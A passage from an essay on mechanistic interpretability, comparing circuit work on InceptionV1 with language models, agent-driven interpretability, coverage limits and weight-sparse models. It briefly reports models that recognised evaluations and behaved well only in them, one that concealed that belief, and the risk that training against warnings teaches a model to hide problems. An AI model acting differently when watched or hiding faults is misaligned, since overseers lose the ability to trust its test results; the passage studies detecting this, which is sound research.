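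The traced circuits also belong to an approximation of the model. The method trains a replacement for some of the model's layers, made of interpretable features, and traces the connections between those features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 small with 589,824 features and reached a token accuracy of 59%, similar to what Anthropic had reported. That figure appears to be the share of cases in which the replacement chooses the same next token as the original. If so, the replacement is far from meeting the standard Goh set in 2019, which was an understandable network that can replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

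Claude Opus 4.6 is the only case in which the work preceded the release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from those words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the original activity. During Anthropic's audit before release, this method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

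An auditor would want to know this before release, and nobody could have learned anything comparable about InceptionV1 in 2014. But it describes the model's state at one moment rather than explaining its weights, so it meets none of the standards used to measure the earlier lag as three, five or six years. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

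Even so, the table is evidence against the fourth premise. Anthropic had tested sparse autoencoders on a small model in 2023 and could apply them to Claude 3 Sonnet within months of its release. But part of that speed comes from access. A company can start studying its own model long before releasing it, so the time from release to publication understates how long the work took.

The premise has held so far for stricter standards. Nobody appears to have rebuilt a large circuit from any of these five models by hand using its explanation, as the Circuits group did with curves, or replaced a whole model with an understandable one. GPT-2 small has now been public for almost eight years, longer than InceptionV1 had been when the group rebuilt the curve circuit.

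Newer tools don't always confirm older findings either. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and in 2023 Hanna and colleagues attributed this to neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. Goodfire looked for the same mechanism with the newer method and found features that fire for large numbers and, surprisingly, one for odd and even numbers. But one of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire had selected the features with a single prompt, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the two methods produced different breakdowns of one of the best-studied behaviours of a small, old model.

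### How much AI agents speed up the work

The fifth premise is about labour, which no longer depends mainly on the number of people. Amodei lists interpretability teams at several large AI companies, along with specialist companies, nonprofits and academics, so the field is far larger than the small group that studied InceptionV1. AI agents could increase the available labour far more, because they can run experiments in parallel and without rest. If each neuron took one agent an hour, 1,000 agents could study the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B in about ten weeks.

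*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) reported that an agent studying vision models still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on too few examples. The first careful tests of agents on circuits in language models came in 2026. In those tests, researchers gave the agent a circuit that someone had already found and asked it what each part does.

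*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six published circuit analyses covering four language models, including the indirect-object circuit. The paper's agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed three to five hypotheses about a component, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and repeated this until it settled on an answer. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component and made 6,382 in all. Its explanations were competitive with the human experts' but did not consistently match them.

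The comparison was a poor test. Claude could recite the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the individual heads. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well as the agent. Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. Published work had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Agents could be useful for this kind of checking, which few people have time to do.

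Khan and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using 84 small artificial circuits whose workings were known by construction. Each circuit has about two components and performs a task such as counting or sorting. The agent had to observe a component, form a hypothesis, and test it by changing the component's activity.

| Measure | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Components assigned the right role, out of five roles | 67% | 79% |
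| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Circuits whose overall task the agent described correctly | 25% | 83% |
| Agent-written code that ran without error | 52% | 93% |

An agent that always chose the most common role would have been right 44% of the time, so the result in the first row is weaker than it looks. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses and went wrong later, through incomplete test plans, failed code or unresolved questions. On a real arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, the best agent explained eight of ten components correctly.

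Testing is an important weak point in this field. Agents already do better than people on some safety research where a program can score the result, but interpretability has few scores that clear. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with human ideas did not help.

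Agents also use interpretability tools that people have built. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their method for describing a model's internal activity in words and asked them to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

Doing the work faster shortens only the part of the lag spent doing it. About 3.75 of the 5.5 years between InceptionV1 and *Zoom In* had passed by mid-2018, when people first began to explain the model's neurons by their weights. Reading the weights took the other 1.75 years.

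| | Before reading the weights | Reading the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 3.75 years | 1.75 years | 5.5 years |
| Reading ten times faster | 3.75 years | 0.175 years | 3.9 years |
| Start at release with tools in hand | 0 | 1.75 years | 1.75 years |
| Both | 0 | 0.175 years | 9 weeks |

Agents that read weights ten times faster would have saved less than a third of the time. Even infinitely fast agents could not have brought the total below 3.75 years. Having the tools ready would have saved more than two thirds of the time, and the agents' speed would have made a large difference to the remainder only once those tools were ready. So it matters whether agents can produce new methods and concepts or mainly apply existing ones.

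So far the published evidence mostly shows agents applying existing methods. They have labelled neurons, explained the parts of given circuits and audited models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that also searches for new features, but finding more features is different from proposing a new kind of thing to look for. People proposed superposition and introduced sparse autoencoders to deal with it, and it was a person, Cammarata, who came to doubt that superposition was needed to explain InceptionV1.

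Agents may still be able to produce such ideas despite that record. Khan and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues gave agents the circuit and specified the kind of answer they wanted, so their tests left little opportunity to propose a new concept. They also used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed. Agents can also speed up conceptual work indirectly. For years, the case for superposition in InceptionV1 depended largely on the one circuit the group had published. Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", which might have exposed a misreading like this one much sooner.

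Some leading teams have moved away from explaining whole models, which is another reason to doubt that labour on this work will grow as the argument requires. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

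One of Lindsey's reasons is that the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more. This makes tools that inspect a model's internal activity more urgent, but it favours quick readings of that activity over slow explanations of the weights. The fifth premise therefore looks weak for labelling and auditing, but it could still hold for a complete account of one model, because the people best placed to direct the agents are busy with other work.

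### Replaced before anyone understands it

InceptionV1 was out of date long before anyone explained it. It won the ImageNet contest in 2014, and a different design won in 2015. The Circuits group chose the older network anyway because it wanted to know how such networks work and did not need the best one. The release of a newer model hardly matters for that purpose, and the group's findings later helped researchers recognise a curve circuit in a vision transformer.

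Timing matters more to someone who has to decide whether a model is safe to use. Suppose a company uses a language model for twelve months from its release. An explanation that takes 5.5 years, or even 1.75, arrives after the company has stopped using the model. One that takes five months, as the first traced circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku did, is available for the remaining seven months. One that takes nine weeks is available for about ten months, and an audit before release covers all twelve.

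Based on results so far, users can expect researchers to list a model's features, trace a few of its circuits and read its internal activity while it is still in service, but not to rebuild a large circuit from its explanation, let alone explain the whole model. The six years between InceptionV1 and its first circuits explain little of that difference, because researchers haven't met the stricter standards for language models of any age, including GPT-2 small, which has been available for longer than the argument requires.

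## Does the partial coverage predict what can be known of language models?

More time would not help if parts of every large network defied explanation. InceptionV1 gives some reason to fear this, because the people who knew it best understood only about 30% of its neurons when they last gave a figure. A pessimist could reason as follows:

1. A dedicated team explained less than a third of a small network that never changed.
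2. Language models have far more parts, and the parts overlap more.
3. Assurance about a model's behaviour requires knowing nearly all of the model.
4. So reverse engineering will not give assurance about language models.

This argument is another reconstruction, since published critics of interpretability mainly cite other cases. It also assumes that whatever stopped the Circuits group would stop later researchers.

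### Why coverage stopped at about 30%

Olah gave the 30% figure in 2020, while the group was still working, and they published no later count. Its implications for language models depend on whether the other neurons were impossible to explain, needed a tool that didn't exist yet, or only needed more people to study them.

In his talk, Olah treated polysemantic neurons as a solvable problem. In his slides, he asked whether some features stay hidden because they are only ever small parts of many neurons, and how researchers could remove this barrier to complete understanding. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find hidden features of this kind in early vision, some of them in neurons that the group had been unable to categorize. Cammarata could interpret nearly every neuron in the last layer of his retrained version of InceptionV1, which suggests that some of the confusion came from the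 original design. Both results are evidence against a limit on understanding that applies to all networks.

A lack of staff is probably why nobody finished the job after 2021, but more people with the same methods could have done little about neurons that responded to unrelated things. A missing tool is therefore the best explanation for most of the gap in coverage, though nobody has repeated the count for the whole network with newer tools.

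The best evidence for a harder limit comes from networks far smaller than InceptionV1. For *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully. ARC argues that models with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

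The curve circuit has over a hundred times as many weights as the network that ARC failed to explain, but the Circuits group worked to a much lower standard. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) describes ARC's intermediate target, which is to estimate a model's loss (a measure of its errors) without running the model on sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling would be with the same amount of computing.

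Suppose a network gets 10% of sequences wrong. A test on 1,000 random sequences would typically measure this error rate to within about one percentage point. An explanation meets the target if someone can use it to estimate the rate from the weights just as accurately, with no more computation than the 1,000 runs. The account of the curve circuit provides no such estimate. By this standard the group had not explained even the curve detectors, so the first premise would overstate how much it had explained.

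### How language models differ from InceptionV1

The most obvious difference between InceptionV1 and language models is size. The 3,000 neurons that the Circuits group understood would be about 0.2% of the 1.6 million in Qwen3-32B. Far more people now work on interpretability, with AI agents to help them, so coverage need not fall in proportion.

Language models also lack the visual symmetry that reduced the curve circuit's 50,000 weights to about 1,000 numbers to explain. Text has no obvious counterpart to rotating a photograph. If each number takes a minute to understand, 1,000 numbers take about 17 hours and 50,000 take about 21 working weeks.

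Language models may contain other kinds of repetition, but Olah wrote in a 2023 essay in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that extensive superposition had made larger patterns much harder to find in them. The essay took most of its examples from the Circuits thread because that work had found many such patterns in vision models.

InceptionV1 has no attention, and each of its weights always connects the same two relative positions in the image. In a language model, the earlier words that an attention head takes information from depend on the text, so researchers have to explain what determines those words as well as what the head copies from them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that the method used to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't fully explain what determines them.

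Overlap between features also makes the weights harder to read. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running list of numbers. Researchers can calculate a "virtual weight" between an earlier feature and a later one from how much their directions in this list overlap. But there are more features than numbers in the list, so many features overlap by accident. According to a 2026 article in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, this would create useless or harmful connections, called interference weights, even if researchers had a perfect set of features.

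For example, suppose the residual stream holds 1,000 numbers and a million earlier features point in random directions. A later feature will typically overlap with each of them by about 0.03. A real connection with a weight of 1 would stand out, but one with a weight of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from roughly 1,500 accidental connections that are at least as strong. Some of these would link features that never occur in the same text, so a circuit diagram would show connections that the model never uses.

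Other differences make language models easier to study. People can describe many features of text in a few words, and an AI model can test such a description on new passages. Researchers can also replace one name in a sentence and leave everything else unchanged, but they can't control a photograph's content so precisely. On the other hand, feature visualization is harder to apply to text because it relies on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words.

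The second premise is therefore stronger for weights than for neurons. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in a modern language model have one main function, a team could describe a larger share of them than the Circuits group described in InceptionV1. The team would still have to work out which of the many connections between those neurons matter.

### How much knowledge assurance requires

"Assurance" in the third premise can mean either a guarantee that a model will never do something, such as deceive its users, or a good chance of noticing if it does. A guarantee does require nearly complete knowledge of the model, because any unexplained part could produce an exception.

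Noticing a problem may require understanding much less of the model. Suppose a deceptive behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and researchers understand 30% of the model's neurons, scattered at random. The chance that they understand none of the 20 is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If the behaviour depends on a single neuron, the chance that they don't understand it is 70%.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, the explained neurons in InceptionV1 were concentrated in early vision, far from the final decisions, rather than scattered at random. Second, understanding one of the 20 neurons may not reveal what the group does. For example, a neuron that fires when someone might check the model's work could serve an honest or dishonest purpose.

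#### The case for complete understanding

Olah's group has long aimed to understand neural networks completely, and it bases its arguments directly on the vision work. In 2020, Olah posed the challenge of fully understanding InceptionV1. Anthropic's 2023 essay on larger patterns, *Interpretability Dreams*, describes the group's superposition research as a foundation and explains how it might become feasible to understand even massive networks.

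Leo Gao of OpenAI makes the case without mentioning vision models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so developers need to know why a safety method works to tell when it will stop working.

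Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding researchers can devise. He doesn't see this as a reason to give up, because researchers can measure progress with weaker tests and then move to stricter ones.

A reader replying to the essay raised a more basic difficulty. Nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, yet being certain of even one answer about it requires knowing the whole model, because hidden structure elsewhere could overturn that answer. This is a problem for supporters who might settle for being able to answer any specific question about the model, given enough time.

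Another reader defends Gao's goal on practical grounds. If developers use a partial reading of a model as a warning signal and train the model until the warning disappears, the model may learn to hide the problem. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly.

#### The case against reverse engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that full reverse engineering is the wrong goal. Their best argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave things out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model probably wouldn't need to be so large. A short explanation is likely to omit rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the cases in which a system does harm.

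The only vision research the essay cites is on feature visualization and on maps of which parts of an image matter to a network, and it takes an illustration from Borowski and colleagues' 2020 study. It doesn't discuss the curve circuit, which partly supports each side. The short program that rebuilt the circuit shows that at least one part of a network was far simpler than its size suggested. But the handmade detectors lost the originals' tolerance for changes in colour and texture, which is the kind of detail Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short explanation to lose.

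In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

Chris Potts responds to this kind of scepticism in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. The comparison is a good defence of the research but a weaker defence of complete understanding, since biologists have learned a great deal without fully explaining any animal.

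Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, just as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour.

#### The case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a position between these two in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team considers near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach but thinks incomplete understanding has already proved useful. It wants researchers to judge their methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that resemble the problems they expect in future ones. Its reasons for changing course all come from language models and don't refer to the vision work.

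The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

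The researchers knew very little about how the model worked, yet they corrected a seriously misleading safety result. This is good evidence against the third premise if assurance means noticing problems. It is weaker evidence for reverse engineering, because the method was close to the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put much more effort into, did no better. The 8% isn't a reliable measure of the model's true rate, since the subtraction only partly solved the problem.

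Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discussed a rough target of detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. Researchers can't know everything a model is thinking, but reaching this target would help alongside other safeguards. A single check would catch a given concept with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Repeated checks could raise this to nearly 90% but no further, because the remaining 10% of concepts would escape every check. If dangerous concepts were more likely than others to be in that 10%, the target would provide less protection than it seems to.

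*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that traces modern mechanistic interpretability back to the Distill articles, warns that models can do far more than researchers can explain, and that behavioural tests alone may miss deception. But it also counts false confidence, based on partial or incorrect understanding, among the dangers of interpretability.

The pessimist's conclusion therefore holds for guarantees, as long as coverage stays low, but not for audits, which can find serious problems in a model that nobody understands well. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or there may be a problem in a part the auditors can't read.

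### Language models built to be readable

Researchers can train language models that are easier to understand instead of trying to explain ordinary ones. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places, and people have fewer connections to follow.

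The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the model outside it was fixed at that part's average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

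One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 9 connections and 12 nodes, each of which is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which mark opened it. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the explanation covers what they do in this task and leaves 32 unexplained.

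A second circuit counts brackets, and the explanation for it passed a harder test. The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. The table shows an example where each opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0 and the threshold is 0.15.

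| Text so far | Opening brackets | Length in tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (correct) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. An explanation that predicts unexpected mistakes is better evidence of understanding than one that only reproduces normal behaviour. It is also relevant to safety, because the mistakes come from the kind of rare inputs that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to miss.

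#### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, only a few times the size of InceptionV1.

Coverage was low even in these models. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took roughly a day of work per circuit. The models in their main comparison of sizes had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. A hundred circuits with nine connections each would cover at most 0.1% of those weights. The Circuits group also had difficulty covering InceptionV1.

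Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use them to learn which circuits to look for in more advanced models. That plan relies on universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models, as did the Circuits group's proposed periodic table of visual features. Gao and colleagues' paper mentions the vision work only once, as the first discovery of circuits in image models.

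The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment worked less well. They suggest applying the method only to important behaviours, such as deception, because explaining everything an advanced model does would take too many resources.

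#### Tests of sparse models in 2026

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with short English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but Drori found that the search for a small circuit can create one the model doesn't use.

In one test, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training on stories would not teach a model this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. A circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.

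In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used to search for circuits, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in those cases, so it must have used a different method.

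Drori blames the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. One reader suggested a stricter procedure, in which a circuit would count only if it still worked when an adversary chose which of the discarded parts to switch back on. The Circuits group's account of curves was less exposed to this problem, because the group read the pattern in the trained weights before building a circuit to match.

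In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights instead of choosing tasks, and asked an AI model to describe when each weight matters. To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied.

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, which recovers 80% of the increase. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.008, which recovers 20%. This description would pass, because the researchers required a recovery of at least 75% where the description applies and at most 25% elsewhere. They also rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of the text. The table gives the share of weights whose descriptions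 passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights explained |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights remained unexplained even in the most readable model. Gao had already warned that random neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, so it is more lenient than the Circuits group's standard for curves. Counting the zeros as explained would raise the sparse models' coverage to about 98% or 99% without adding to what is known about how they work.

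Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activity instead of weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons, of which only eight per layer can be active at a time. An AI model used descriptions of 100 random neurons to predict when they would fire, and was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's confidence in its answer, and the median was 12. The researchers found these small circuits by switching everything else off, so the circuits may have the same weakness that Drori found.

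Limiting activity may also require a smaller increase in model size than limiting weights. In this study, when the number of active neurons was cut from 64 to 8, layers had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep performance the same. But the result comes from a very small model, and nobody knows whether it holds for a large one.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work from an existing model instead of training a new one. They approximate each of its weight matrices as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between the two is connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 small, with some further training to correct the accumulated errors. They also replaced one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights. For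 single matrices, the method matched the accuracy of earlier replacements while using less than 1% as much data.

This partly answers Google DeepMind's objection that readable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced systems. However, Yan and colleagues mainly measured how few connections a task needs, and they inspected only selected units for meaning. A unit with few connections is easier to trace, but someone still has to find out what it represents, as the Circuits group did for each neuron in InceptionV1.
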